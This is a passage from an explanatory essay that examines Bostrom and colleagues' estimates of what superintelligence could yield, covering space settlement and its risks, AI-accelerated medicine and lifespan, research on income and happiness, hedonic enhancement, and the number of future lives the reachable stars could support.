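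If the universe were 63% full, the number of available stars would fall by a factor of less than three, far less than the hundredfold range in Bostrom and colleagues' estimate of 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ reachable stars. Competition for the remaining stars would matter more. In *Implications of a search for intergalactic civilizations* (2021), a civilisation expands until it meets a rival or until cosmic acceleration puts further galaxies out of reach. *Long-term implications of observing an expanding cosmological civilization* (Olson, 2016) finds that almost any plausible sighting of another expanding civilisation would mean some limit on our own expansion. Bostrom and colleagues' estimate is therefore best read as the number of stars humanity could reach if there were no other civilisations nearby.

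### Would it be wise to build them?

Carl Sagan and William Newman answered Tipler in 1983 by arguing that nobody sensible would build a self-replicating probe. According to *Cosmological thinking* (2010), their reason was that the descendants of a single probe, if they multiplied without limit, could turn the galaxy's entire mass into copies of themselves within two million years. A species clever enough to build such a probe would also see the danger. Barlow (2012), in *Galactic exploration by directed self-replicating probes*, notes that a later review found little merit in some criticisms of these probes. Sagan and Newman's argument gives a strong reason not to build them, but it is weak support for predicting that nobody will, since that would require every potential builder in the galaxy to be careful.

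Copying errors could also, after enough generations, turn a line of probes designed to explore into one that strips inhabited planets. Armstrong and Sandberg's plan reduces this risk because only two or three journeys separate the Sun from the last star. But each arrival involves a lot of copying, since turning 30 grams into half the mass of Mercury takes about 80 doublings. Most of that mass could be ordinary collectors, which cannot pass on their faults, but the factories that make more factories would need very reliable checks.

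In *Dark Skies* (2020), the political scientist Daniel Deudney argues that large-scale expansion into space would make human extinction more likely, even if the machines worked perfectly. The ability to deflect asteroids away from Earth could also be used to aim them at it. Settlers on separate worlds might grow apart until they no longer thought of one another as the same species, and they would have few shared institutions to prevent a war. Deudney points out that the main military use of rockets so far has been to carry nuclear weapons. He would give up colonisation, at least for a very long time, and use space to protect Earth.

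The intergalactic plan is a stronger example of his point than asteroids are. A fusion probe at launch carries as much energy as 200,000 megatons of TNT, far more than all the nuclear weapons in the world. Anyone who owned a launcher that could reach other galaxies could also destroy any city in the solar system.

Supporters of settlement usually reply that a civilisation on many worlds is harder to destroy. Ord compares it to a species, which can outlive any of its members. This argument is convincing for disasters that stay in one place, such as a nearby supernova or a plague on one planet. It is much less convincing for hostile machines and wars, which could spread by the same means as the settlers. Ord warns that war or ideology could spread between settlements for as long as they remain in contact. Settlement would probably make people safer if they learned to control these dangers before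 spreading out, but if they spread out first, Deudney could well be right.

### Racing for the sky

A civilisation might have reason to hurry to distant galaxies if a rival could reach them first, though the expansion of space alone is no reason to, since a year's delay puts so few of them out of reach. Armstrong and Sandberg describe two civilisations that would both be content to leave the universe empty. Each fears that the other will take the galaxies and use them against it. Launching takes few resources, so each launches first as a precaution, which looks like an attack to the other. The same could happen between countries or companies in the solar system.

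An early lead could be decisive. Solar collectors that start at one square kilometre and surround the Sun within 31 years must grow in area about 3.4-fold a year on average. A competitor who started three years later at the same pace would have about a fortieth of the power, and there is only one Mercury to build from. The winner would control most of the Sun's light. It could send probes to every reachable galaxy with orders to stop anybody else from building there, and if the orders could not be changed, they might outlast the people who gave them. However, a group that left early enough, in a direction nobody noticed, could travel too fast for pursuers ever to catch it.

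A race to settle space could also use up many of the resources the settlers are competing for. Robin Hanson has argued that if settlers move in short hops, the ones who burn resources fastest will stay at the front, until the frontier is occupied by people who save nothing for later. Armstrong and Sandberg answer that their probes go straight to their targets, which leaves few generations in which such habits could evolve. But competitors could waste resources to arrive first even if no such habits evolved. A fusion probe needs about 90 million times as much mass to stop from 99% of light speed as from 80%. It would reach a galaxy 100 million light years away 24 million years before the slower probe. That head start could matter against a rival, but without one it would hardly justify the extra mass.

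Two rivals who agreed to divide the galaxies could send slow, light probes and each end up with more than they would without a deal. They would have to agree before either had a commanding lead, because a clear leader would have little to gain from sharing. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bars countries from claiming territory in space, but it does not settle who may dismantle a planet.

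## How much could health and lifespan improve?

Bostrom expects superintelligence to develop cures for all diseases and treatments that restore old people to youthful health. He calculates that people could then expect to live about another 1,400 years. The treatments would have to reverse ageing, which medicine cannot yet do in people.

### The compressed 21st century

The best-known forecast of how AI could speed up medicine is in Dario Amodei's 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. Amodei runs the AI company Anthropic and has worked in biology and neuroscience. He imagines AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, runs in millions of copies and works 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He predicts that within 5 to 10 years of its arrival, biology and medicine would make as much progress as human researchers would make in 50 to 100 years. He calls this the "compressed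 21st century".

His AI would do a biologist's whole job. Besides analysing data, it would propose hypotheses, design experiments and run them through laboratory robots or human assistants. It could also find ideas that people have overlooked. For example, scientists knew about CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, in the 1980s but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes.

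Amodei thinks new tools matter most for progress in biology. He estimates that about one major discovery a year, often a new way to measure or alter cells, accounts for more than half of that progress. AI could simulate how a drug behaves in the body, so that fewer bad drugs reach patients. AlphaFold already predicts the shapes of proteins, which helps chemists design drug molecules to fit them. Its creators won a Nobel Prize for it in 2024.

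He expects AI to increase the rate of major discoveries at least tenfold. His evidence is that a few researchers make many of them, that some could have come years earlier, and that successful projects often began small. This suggests that talent is scarce. But it is easy to see in hindsight that a discovery could have been made earlier, and nobody records the equally clever ideas that led nowhere.

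Amodei doubts that the speed-up could reach a hundredfold, because many experiments must be done in sequence, like the wheat breeder's harvests. Five rounds of mouse studies at six months each take two and a half years, however clever the researchers are. More intelligence also can't fully make up for poor data, work out all of the body's chemistry or override the law. Amodei is open to the idea of a thousand years of progress in 5 to 10 years, but very sceptical about a hundred years in one.

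Readers on the forum LessWrong objected that Amodei's essay gives no reason for AI to stay close to the level of the best humans. One suggested that human-like robots could speed up experiments at least tenfold. Amodei accepts in a footnote that AI would keep getting smarter, but predicts that other limits would soon matter more. This is convincing for anything that depends on how fast a mouse ages, but less convincing for delays caused by a shortage of laboratories or technicians, since a superintelligence could supply both.

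His specific predictions include the prevention or treatment of nearly all natural infectious disease, the prevention of Alzheimer's, and a lifespan of about 150 years. He also thinks cancer deaths could fall by 95% or more, and notes that cancer death rates have been falling by about 2% a year. At that pace they would fall by 64% in 50 years and 87% in a century, so even compressing a full century of progress at the current rate would not achieve a 95% reduction.

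### One divided by 0.0007

Bostrom's figure of 1,400 years comes from the death rate of young adults. In rich countries, between 0.05% and 0.08% of healthy people in their early twenties die each year. He supposes that rejuvenation could permanently hold everyone's annual risk of death at about 0.07%.

When a risk stays the same, the average wait is one divided by the risk. Someone who rolls a die until it shows a six needs six rolls on average, because the chance each time is one in six. In the same way, if the yearly risk of death is m, the share of people still alive after t years is about e^(−m×t), and adding up those shares over all future years gives an average remaining life of

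1 ÷ m = 1 ÷ 0.0007 ≈ 1,400 years

Half the population would die within about 990 years. The average lifespan would be higher because a few people would live for many thousands of years. The average is also sensitive to the yearly risk of death. It would be 2,000 years at a risk of 0.05% and 1,250 years at 0.08%.

The calculation assumes that everyone gets the treatment and that it keeps working for centuries. Bostrom considers the result conservative, because most deaths among young adults come from accidents and other external causes, which superintelligence could also reduce. But young adults' death rates in peaceful countries are poor evidence of the risk from rare disasters. If there were also a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of a catastrophe that killed everyone, the average would drop to about 590 years.

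The treatment would also have to make old people young again. An 80-year-old in a rich country has about a 5% chance of dying each year. If medicine only stopped ageing at that point, the same formula would give 20 more years.

### Curing one disease at a time

Medicine today mostly treats diseases separately and leaves ageing alone. After about the age of 30, a person's yearly risk of death doubles roughly every eight years, a pattern that the actuary Benjamin Gompertz described in 1825. If doctors could halve the risk at every age, a person of 70 would be as safe as a person of 62 is now, and life expectancy would rise by about eight years. More generally, preventing a share p of deaths at every age adds about

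8 × log₂(1 ÷ (1 − p)) years

| Share of deaths prevented at every age | Years added to life expectancy |
|---|---|
| 20% (roughly cancer's share in the United States) | 2.6 |
| 50% | 8 |
| 75% | 16 |
| 90% | 27 |
| 99% | 53 |

A complete cure for cancer would spare millions of families enormous suffering but add less than three years to the average lifespan, because most of the people it saved would soon be at risk from other diseases. ZME Science reports that the demographer Jay Olshansky compares this to Whac-a-Mole, where each mole is a disease and the moles come up faster the longer people live.

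Bostrom also considers a case in which ageing remains untreated and people gain only 20 years. By this formula, doctors would have to prevent more than four fifths of deaths at every age to add those 20 years.

Slowing ageing would do much more. Suppose a treatment taken from the age of 30 made the risk of death double every 16 years instead of every 8. People would then face at 144 the risk they now face at 87. *Tragedy and delight*, an article on the ethics of slowing ageing, points out that they would also be healthier, since age-related illness would be much rarer at any given age.

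### Routes to rejuvenation

*Why We Can Thrive past Seventy‐Five* describes several methods researchers have already used to lengthen the lives of animals. Silencing a single gene involved in insulin signalling nearly doubled the lifespan of a worm. Other treatments clear senescent cells, which have stopped working properly and release signals that inflame surrounding cells. A more ambitious method, reprogramming, resets the chemical marks that control which genes a cell uses, and has extended the remaining lives of old animals.

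Amodei adds that some drugs lengthen the maximum lifespan of rats by 25% to 50%, and that some turtles live for 200 years. The turtles show that a large animal can live that long, but not that a human can. People also live far longer than worms or rats, so their bodies may already make some of the repairs that these treatments provide.

*Self‐Giving and Reflections on Life Extension*, whose authors include a cancer cell biologist, doubts that any of the leading proposals would let people live as long as they liked. The body's parts depend on one another so closely that interfering with ageing may do serious harm elsewhere. For example, a cell reprogrammed to too early a state can stop functioning as a skin or liver cell and start to form a tumour.

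There is much less evidence from people. Fight Aging!'s *Progress Isn't Fast Enough* considers it foolish to bet against radical life extension this century, but concedes that treatments aimed at ageing itself are not yet widely used in clinics. The reason it gives for optimism is the number of companies now working on the causes of ageing. Their work is a reason to expect results eventually, but does not show how large the results will be.

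People alive now might benefit even from imperfect treatments, if better ones arrived in time. A 60-year-old who gained 20 years could live to see the next advance. If treatments added more than a year to remaining life expectancy every year, people could keep ahead of ageing indefinitely. In *Escape Velocity*, de Grey (2004) argued that modest success could lead to far larger gains in this way. Amodei thinks a lifespan of 150 might be enough to reach this "escape velocity", although he sees no guarantee that human biology allows it.

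### What thirty years of death records can show

Amodei calls a lifespan of 150 "on trend", because life expectancy nearly doubled in the twentieth century, from about 40 to 75. As he acknowledges, much of that gain came from preventing deaths in childhood. Preventing a death at 85 usually adds only a few years of life, compared with perhaps 70 at age five.

The trend has also slowed. *Implausibility of Radical Life Extension in Humans in the Twenty-First Century* (Olshansky et al., 2024) examined death rates from 1990 to 2019 in the eight countries with the longest-lived populations, Hong Kong and the United States, and found that life expectancy rose by less and less. The ageing researcher William Mair said in an interview, *Life expectancy may be reaching upper limits* (Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, 2024), that maximum lifespan did not change. More people were living into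 old age and then dying at similar ages.

Olshansky and colleagues conclude that the share of people who survive to 100 is unlikely to exceed 15% of women and 5% of men. Hong Kong is already close to those limits. According to Scientific American's *Human Longevity May Have Reached its Upper Limit*, they expect 12.8% of girls and 4.4% of boys born there in 2019 to reach 100, compared with 3.1% and 1.3% in the United States. The doctor Peter Attia explains in his account of the paper that for Japanese women to have a life expectancy of 110, about 70% would have to reach 100 and 6% would have to reach 150. Olshansky and colleagues count a gain in life expectancy of three years per decade as radical life extension, while escape velocity requires a gain of more than ten years per decade.

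The paper's method cannot estimate the effect of slowing ageing, because nobody in the data had received a treatment that did so. It can show what to expect if medicine keeps fighting diseases separately, and the result agrees with the table above. The paper makes the same exception, calling radical life extension implausible this century "unless the processes of biological aging can be markedly slowed" (quoted in Farrelly (2024), *Nature Aging Analysis on Radical Life Extension*).

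The forecast may be too pessimistic even for ordinary medicine. *Potential and challenges for sustainable progress in human longevity* notes that life expectancy is still rising in some of the longest-lived parts of Spain, Italy and Switzerland. Many experts in the 1960s also thought that death rates had little further to fall, but better prevention and treatment of heart disease then lowered them again. Judging by the table, a similar advance against cancer or dementia would add years rather than decades. Bostrom's figure therefore depends much more on whether anyone can treat ageing than on who is right about past trends.

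### Leaving the body

Mind uploading, which means scanning a person's brain to make an emulation like those in Hanson's forecast, would avoid having to repair an ageing body. Bostrom suggests that uploaded people could make regular backup copies and live vastly longer than 1,400 years. After an accident, someone with a week-old backup would lose a week of memories.

Amodei thinks uploading is almost certainly possible in principle but probably more than 5 to 10 years away, even with powerful AI. Better scanning would not settle whether the person in the computer is the one who was scanned or a copy who remembers being them. Bostrom's figure does not depend on the answer, since it is based only on rejuvenation.

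### An AI-designed drug for scarred lungs

Insilico Medicine's rentosertib shows how far AI-designed drugs had come by late 2026. It treats idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, an age-related disease in which scar tissue slowly spreads through the lungs. AI identified the protein TNIK as a target, and generative AI designed a molecule to block it. Getting from the target to a candidate drug took about 18 months, according to *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models*. A trial in 78 healthy people then found the drug safe enough to continue testing.

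In *A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis*, Xu, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested the drug in 71 Chinese patients, who took one of three dosing schedules or a placebo for 12 weeks. The main measure of benefit was forced vital capacity, the most air a person can blow out after a full breath. It rose by an average of 98.4 millilitres in patients on the highest single dose, 60 mg once a day, and fell by 20.3 millilitres in the placebo group, according to *The Shared Pathological Niche in Pulmonary Fibrosis*. *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline* reports side effects including liver problems, diarrhoea and low potassium.

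The result is promising, but each group had only about 18 patients, so a few unusual cases could have changed the averages a lot. Patients on 60 mg also reported less trouble with coughing, but the findings on quality of life were inconclusive. AJMC's *AI-Derived Therapy for IPF Shows Potential in Phase 2a Trial* reports that Xu and colleagues called for longer trials with more varied patients.

A larger trial began in September 2026. Excélsior's *Medicamento descubierto por IA entra en ensayo de Fase III* reports a target of 320 patients at 47 centres in China. Patients will take rentosertib or a placebo for a year, and the researchers will compare how fast lung capacity declines in the two groups. The lead investigator expects approval three to four years after the trial's start if all goes well (Insilico Medicine, 2026).

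The company also reports that rentosertib lowered patients' biological age on six ageing clocks, which estimate age from measurements of the body. A reliable clock would let researchers test a treatment for ageing without waiting decades for people to die. Amodei thinks such a measure may be what ageing research most needs, provided that a drug can't improve the score without slowing ageing. The rentosertib result does not yet show that the drug slows ageing, because the patients had a serious lung disease, and a drug that eased it might make their blood look younger without extending a healthy person's life.

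Insilico now takes an average of 13 months to get from the start of a project to a candidate drug, compared with two and a half to four years for the rest of the industry, according to *AI Meets IPF*, an article by company scientists. They also wrote in 2025 that no drug from AI-powered discovery had yet completed clinical testing. So far, AI has saved the most time before human trials begin. If it had designed Insilico's drug rentosertib in an afternoon, patients would have got the drug about 18 months sooner.

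### From one patient to everyone

Better drugs would shorten some trials. Many trials are slow because the drugs barely work, and researchers need thousands of patients to tell a small benefit from chance. The number falls with the square of the benefit, so a drug that works ten times as well needs about a hundredth as many patients. Regulators also move faster when a treatment clearly works. They approved the mRNA vaccines against COVID-19 in nine months, and Amodei thinks two months would arguably have been enough.

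A powerful rejuvenation treatment might be quick to test in old people. Among a thousand 80-year-olds, about 50 would normally die within a year. If only 25 died in a treated group of the same size, the difference would probably not be due to chance. Researchers would learn almost nothing from the same trial in 25-year-olds, because they would expect fewer than one death in each group. Safety takes longer to establish. Researchers need about 3,000 patients without a single case of a side effect to be fairly sure that it affects fewer than one person in a thousand. They also can't check in advance whether a treatment will still be safe after 300 years.

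Manufacturers would then have to make enough of it. A pill is usually easy to produce in bulk, but CAR-T therapy for cancer is much harder because technicians have to take out each patient's own immune cells and reprogram them to attack the tumour. If rejuvenation worked the same way, and factories could treat a million people in the first year and doubled their capacity annually, they would take another 13 years to reach eight billion people a year. Automated factories might shorten that wait.

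Amodei points out that medicines, unlike some other useful technologies, generally reach patients once regulators approve them. But approval does not give everyone access. Many people in poor countries waited much longer for COVID-19 vaccines than people in rich ones, and a treatment needed every few years would have to reach patients repeatedly.

For these reasons, Bostrom thinks AI just short of full general intelligence would probably not cut death rates quickly. Most new treatments would still have to go through long trials and then spread around the world. He allows that an effective treatment for ageing could arrive before such AI is fully deployed, especially if the AI is several decades away. With such a treatment, people could accept a longer wait for safer AI.

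The same delays could follow a successful launch, although in Bostrom's simple model mortality drops at once. A superintelligence would shorten the delays by designing better trials and building factories sooner, but it wouldn't eliminate them. About 15% of 90-year-olds die each year, and the risk rises with age, so fewer than one in five would survive a ten-year wait.

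## How much better could people's lives be to live?

A healthy person can still be lonely, anxious or bored, so curing every disease would not make every life good. The inner realm also includes richer experience and deeper understanding. Bostrom and colleagues cite three earlier works on this realm, one by the philosopher David Pearce and two by Bostrom.

Pearce (1995), in *The Hedonistic Imperative*, predicts that biotechnology will abolish suffering in all sentient life over the next thousand years or so. He argues that pain, worry and discontent evolved because they helped animals pass on their genes, regardless of how they affected the animals' wellbeing, and that a different biology could keep people safe and motivated without them. The current abstract of his manifesto, published by BLTC Research, calls the project "ambitious, implausible, but technically feasible" and adds AI-assisted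 drug discovery to the tools.

Bostrom's *Transhumanist Values* (2005) argues that human brains can have only a small part of all possible thoughts and feelings. A chimpanzee cannot imagine what people get from a novel, and people may be just as unable to imagine what a more capable mind would enjoy. Bostrom's *Letter from Utopia* (2008) is written as a letter from a possible future person, who asks readers to remember the best moment of their lives, and then to secure longer life, expand their minds and raise their well-being. The letter writer adds that a world without music would be much poorer, and that there may be other things as good as music that we cannot perceive.

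People could probably feel as they do in their best hours far more often, because human brains already produce those feelings and some people are cheerful nearly all the time. The case for entirely new kinds of experience depends on analogy. Some birds see ultraviolet light, which shows that a mind can have senses we lack, but nobody knows how much a new sense would improve a person's life.

Superintelligence could improve people's experience by making them richer, by improving other circumstances such as health and free time, or by changing their moods and abilities directly. Researchers know most about the effect of money.

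### What more money does

In 2010 Daniel Kahneman and Angus Deaton analysed more than 450,000 answers to an American survey that asked whether people had felt happy, worried or sad for much of the previous day. Average happiness rose with income up to about $75,000 a year and then levelled off. For *Experienced well-being rises with income, even above $75,000* (2021), the psychologist Matthew Killingsworth prompted 33,391 employed Americans on their phones, typically three times a day for several weeks, to rate how they felt at that moment. Average happiness kept rising with income above $75,000, by about the same amount for each doubling.

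The two sides then reanalysed the phone data together and found both patterns in it (Killingsworth, Kahneman and Mellers, 2023, *Income and emotional well-being*). The table gives the slope of happiness against log income for the less happy people at each level of income.

| Position in the happiness ranking | Slope below $100,000 | Slope above $100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 5th percentile (very unhappy) | 2.34 | 0.25 |
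| 15th percentile | 1.90 | 0.34 |
| 25th percentile | 1.52 | 1.12 |
| 35th percentile | 1.26 | 1.21 |

For the least happy 15% or so, happiness almost stopped rising with income above $100,000, perhaps because money does little for bereavement or clinical depression. For the happiest 30%, it rose faster above that level. Kahneman and Deaton had missed this because their questions allowed only yes or no answers. People with high incomes averaged 89% of the maximum score for positive feelings, so the survey could not distinguish people who were content from those who were very happy.

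Arslan (2024), in *The miseries that remain may yet be alleviated*, doubts that even the unhappy reach a plateau. The joint study had assumed a break at $100,000 instead of estimating one, and its method allowed happiness to jump at that point. When he estimated the curve's shape from the data, a straight line fitted about as well. Any flattening might begin only above $200,000, where the data covered few people.

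The overall effect is small, however. Median happiness differed by only about five points out of 100 between household incomes of $15,000 and $250,000, or about 1.2 points for each of roughly four doublings of income. If the pattern continued, and if money caused the difference in happiness, making everyone a thousand times richer would add about 12 points.

A later paper by Killingsworth found a larger gap at the top. *Money and Happiness* (2024) compares 33,269 Americans on a wide range of incomes with two groups of wealthy people, one of 49 and one of 2,129. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *Can Money Buy Happiness for Millionaires*, people on low incomes rated their satisfaction with life just above 4 out of 7, and the wealthy close to 6. But satisfaction is a judgement about one's life as a whole, and nobody asked the wealthy how they felt from moment to moment. Xataka On's *To No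 One's Surprise, a Recent Study Has Revealed That Money Does* notes that Killingsworth published the paper himself, without peer review. *Money Does Not Always Buy Happiness, but Are Richer People Less Happy* cites American and German studies in which people's incomes did not predict their happiness during the day.

None of these comparisons shows that money made people happier, since happier people may earn more. Lotteries are a better test because chance picks the winners. Lindqvist, Östling and Cesarini (2020), in *Long-Run Effects of Lottery Wealth on Psychological Well-Being*, surveyed Swedish players 5 to 22 years after a draw. Winners of large prizes were more satisfied with their lives than similar players who had not won, and the difference showed no sign of fading after more than a decade. The effects on happiness and mental health were significantly smaller, so money seems to improve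 how people judge their lives more than how they feel from day to day.

### Getting used to it

Pearce claims that the joy of winning the lottery or getting married soon fades. He blames the hedonic treadmill, the tendency to return to a usual level of happiness, or set point, after good and bad events. The Swedish lottery winners are evidence against the strict version of this claim, as are the lasting changes after marriage and unemployment described in *Social comparison and segregation reveal well-being traps*. Set points differ between people, most are above neutral, and they can move. In Nautilus' *Does More Money Make Us Happier*, Killingsworth calls the idea "a little bit overblown".

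Partial adaptation would still matter a great deal if everyone became rich together. In many countries, richer people are happier than their poorer neighbours, yet decades of growth have not clearly raised average happiness. Economists call this the Easterlin paradox. One explanation is that people's expectations rise with their incomes. Another is that people compare themselves with their neighbours, whose incomes are rising too. If either is right, even 12 points may be too much to expect from a thousandfold rise in everyone's income.

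Other changes in circumstances could improve lives more. In Kahneman and Deaton's data, a fourfold difference in income mattered about as much as whether it was the weekend, and less than a third as much as a headache. For someone who has a headache every day, a cure might improve life far more than great wealth would. If machines did all the work, every day could be as free as a weekend, although the lasting effects of unemployment suggest that free time isn't always welcome. But people who lose their jobs today also lose income and standing, so their unhappiness is a poor guide to a world in which nobody needs a job.

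If people adapt to much of what happens to them, the largest gains may come from changing the level of happiness they return to. Pearce compares this adaptation to a thermostat. An extra radiator won't keep a room warmer for long if the thermostat then turns down the boiler.

### Resetting the thermostat

Pearce's main historical example is iproniazid, a drug that doctors gave to tuberculosis patients in the early 1950s. After a few weeks many of the patients became exceptionally happy, though most had not been depressed before. Unlike users of recreational drugs, they did not need increasing doses to maintain the effect. The drug belongs to a class that slows the breakdown of serotonin, dopamine and related brain chemicals. This anecdote is suggestive, but later drugs have been disappointing, and by his own account most antidepressants do only modestly better than a placebo. Some people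 are born with a high set point and stay cheerful without being manic, which is better evidence that a high set point is compatible with ordinary life.

Pearce suggests "gradients" of well-being rather than the same constant bliss for everybody. When researchers wire rats so that pressing a lever stimulates the reward circuits in their brains, the rats will press it for days instead of eating or sleeping. A person in that state would be no use to anyone. With gradients, people would still feel better or worse depending on what happened, but between good and wonderful. A cook who burned the dinner would feel less good than usual, and would still have a reason to watch the pan next time. Pearce also points out that higher dopamine tends to make people want to do more.

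The psychologist Brock Bastian criticises this project in *The Other Side of Happiness* (2018), arguing that people need some pain to be happy. Pearce answers that the wired rats need no lows to enjoy their highs. That shows that pleasure can exist without contrast, but not that people could live this way without neglecting their marriages or careers. The practical danger is losing useful emotions. Fear keeps people away from cliffs, and guilt makes them apologise. Bostrom's letter therefore warns that "fools will build fools' paradises" and advises readers to wait until they have the wisdom to redesign their feelings well. A superintelligence might work out which feelings people could safely lose, but that is a far harder problem than finding a drug that makes them cheerful.

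### The experience machine

Whether a permanent good mood would make a life better depends on what well-being is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes motivational hedonism, the claim that only pleasure and pain motivate us, from ethical hedonism, the claim that only pleasure and pain matter. Pearce uses both, treating motivational hedonism as a rule of thumb. He argues that people who already spend their lives seeking happiness should welcome a method that works.

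On a desire-based account, a life goes well if the person gets what they want. The philosopher Chris Heathwood discusses a version that counts only desires for things for their own sake. On this version, if you want to turn on the CD player only to hear the Pixies, hearing the Pixies benefits you but turning on the player doesn't. On an objective-list account, some things, such as friendship, knowledge and achievement, are good for people whether or not they want or enjoy them.

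Robert Nozick devised the best-known test of these accounts in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He imagined a machine that could give you any experience you liked. You would believe you were writing a great novel or making a friend while you floated in a tank with electrodes in your brain. Nozick thought most people would refuse to plug in, because they want to do things and not just feel as if they were doing them. If the experiences are good enough, a hedonist must say that life in the tank is better. On the desire account, that life is bad for anyone who wants a real friend, and on the objective-list account, it lacks most of what belongs on the list.

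The refusal may partly reflect a dislike of change. In 2010 the philosopher Felipe De Brigard asked students to imagine they were already in such a machine and could leave. Roughly half chose to stay. If contact with reality were all that mattered to them, nearly all should have left. Their answers suggest that people care about both reality and the quality of their experience.

Direct changes to the mind also create a difficulty for desire accounts. A technology that could change what people want could make their desires easy to satisfy, for example by giving them a passion for counting blades of grass. Few people would consider this the best kind of life, which is a reason to give weight to the desires people have before the change. But earlier desires can't always take priority, because a child's wishes are a poor guide to what will be good for her at forty.

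Much of the promised improvement counts as a gain on all three accounts, including relief from chronic pain, closer friendships and a better understanding of the people one lives with. The accounts disagree most about futures that rely mainly on pleasure.

### When machines do everything better

A world that solved all its problems might leave people with nothing worth doing. In *Deep Utopia* (2024), Bostrom calls the loss of paid work shallow redundancy, because people could still find purpose in their free time. Deep redundancy would also remove the practical reason for much of what they do in that time. Someone who runs to keep fit could take a pill instead. Someone studying Spanish could have a machine write the language into her brain, and a robot might be better than any parent at soothing a baby. The objection is that effort would then become a kind of pretence, because people would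 have no reason to do badly what a machine could do at once.

Bostrom replies that several good things would remain even if purpose did not. People could feel great pleasure, have experiences rich in beauty and understanding, and do things for their own sake. He also argues that some kinds of purpose would survive. People can adopt artificial purposes, as they do in games. A chess player could ask a computer for the best move, but her aim is to win by her own thinking, and the computer cannot do that for her. Other purposes come from culture and from people's ties to one another. If a bride wants her father to speak at her wedding, a robot with a better speech is no substitute. Nor could a robot replace the person who made a promise to a dead friend, or the people who keep a tradition going by taking part in it.

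Chess gives some support to this reply, since millions of people still play even though computers have been better than the world champion since the late 1990s. But today's players still have serious things at stake elsewhere in their lives, and nobody has tested whether games and traditions can fill a whole life for everyone. Bostrom accepts that one kind of purpose would largely disappear, the kind a nurse has when a patient will die without her. That would be a real loss if achievement is itself good for people. But this kind of purpose requires someone else to be in danger, and nobody would let malaria continue in order to preserve it.

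### Would it still be you?

Critics such as Leon Kass and Francis Fukuyama fear that enhancement will undermine human dignity. *In defense of posthuman dignity* (Bostrom, 2005) replies that people with greatly altered capacities could have dignity too. This does not fully answer the worry about authenticity, which is most convincing in the case of grief. A widow is sad because of what she has lost. If a treatment kept her in high spirits at the funeral, her feelings would no longer reflect her loss, and her friends might wonder whether she had loved her husband. A large enough change might even make her a different person, in which case the treatment would have replaced her instead of helping her.

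Pearce's gradients are a partial answer, since a widow with a higher set point would still feel much worse than usual. Bostrom adds in his letter that the transformation could be as gradual as a baby's growth into an adult. But a baby has no marriage or life's work to lose, and a woman who gradually stopped caring about her children would take no comfort from how slowly it happened. In *Why I want to be a posthuman when I grow up*, Bostrom (2008) argues that some posthuman lives would be very worthwhile and that it could be very good for human beings to become posthuman. Only the second claim requires the person to survive the change, and it is the one that matters to somebody deciding whether to accept treatment.

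A change of mood need not threaten identity. The psychiatrist Peter Kramer, in *Listening to Prozac* (1993), describes a patient who felt like herself on the drug but not after she stopped taking it. People could also make changes in small steps and reverse the ones they disliked. But their approval alone would not show that a change had gone well. Pearce observes that someone in a euphoric mania feels that everything is right and cannot believe otherwise. Better evidence would be whether the person still loved the same people and kept promises, and whether those who had known them before the treatment still recognised them.

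## How much value could the available resources yield?

To estimate the ceiling on attainable value, researchers first work out how many lives the reachable stars could support, then ask how valuable that many lives would be. This ethical question affects the estimate far more than the first step, which is mostly arithmetic.

### From stars to lives

Bostrom and colleagues give two estimates for the remaining lifetime of the universe: about 10³⁵ biological human lives, or about 10⁵⁸ digital minds. Both come from Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. For the biological estimate, he starts with about 10²⁰ stars and supposes that one in ten has a planet people could live on, perhaps after engineers had changed its climate. Each of these planets supports a billion people for a billion years, and each person lives for a century:

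10²⁰ × 1/10 × 10⁹ people × 10⁷ centuries = 10³⁵ lives

About 10¹¹ people have been born so far, so there could be 10²⁴ future people for each of them. If probes could reach only 10¹⁸ stars, the total number of future people would be 10³³.

Digital minds would need energy instead of farmland. At Landauer's minimum energy per bit, a computer at room temperature that used all of the Sun's light could erase about 10⁴⁷ bits a second. Bostrom multiplies this by 10²⁰ stars and by 10¹⁸ seconds (about 30 billion years) of starlight, which gives 10⁸⁵ operations. If a century of human experience takes about 10²⁷ operations, the total is

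10⁸⁵ ÷ 10²⁷ = 10⁵⁸ lives

The digital estimate is so much larger mainly because the computers use all of a star's light. Earth receives less than a billionth of the Sun's light, and human bodies use very little of that.

Nobody knows how much computation a mind needs. If it took a billion times more than Bostrom assumes, the available resources could still support 10⁴⁹ lives. The assumption that simulated minds would be conscious matters much more, because if they weren't, nobody would be living those lives.

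### Is twice as much twice as good?

Suppose that resources grow 10²⁰-fold, and let c be the multiple of today's level. Here are three simple ways to turn c into value.

| Resources (c) | Linear: c | Logarithmic: ln c | Bounded: 1 − 1/c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 | 100 | 4.6 | 0.99 |
| 10¹⁰ | 10¹⁰ | 23 | 0.9999999999 |
| 10²⁰ | 10²⁰ | 46 | almost exactly 1 |

The units differ, so the numbers are comparable only within a column. Linear value grows 10²⁰-fold, and almost none of the gain comes from the first hundredfold rise in resources. Logarithmic value gains about 46 units, a tenth of them from that first rise, because it increases by the same amount each time resources double. Bounded value can gain at most 1, and 99% of that comes from the first hundredfold rise.

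The difference is clearer in a choice between a certain hundredfold increase in resources and a gamble on the full 10²⁰-fold increase, with no increase if you lose. On the linear function, the gamble is worth taking if your chance of winning is better than one in 10¹⁸. On the logarithmic function, the chance must be better than one in ten, and on the bounded function, better than 99 in 100.

Linear value fits total utilitarianism, under which value is the sum of everyone's well-being and a second galaxy of happy people is worth as much as the first. Logarithmic value resembles the benefit people get from spending money on themselves. In the income surveys described earlier, each doubling of income went with about the same small gain in happiness.

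Bounded value suits aims that people can fully achieve, such as ending poverty or keeping a particular forest standing. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that if the world economy were 50 to 75 times its 2017 size, 5% of its output would be enough to give everyone on Earth $40,000 a year. Reaching that size takes about six doublings. A 10²⁰-fold rise takes about 66, and the last 60 would add little for someone who wanted only to end poverty.

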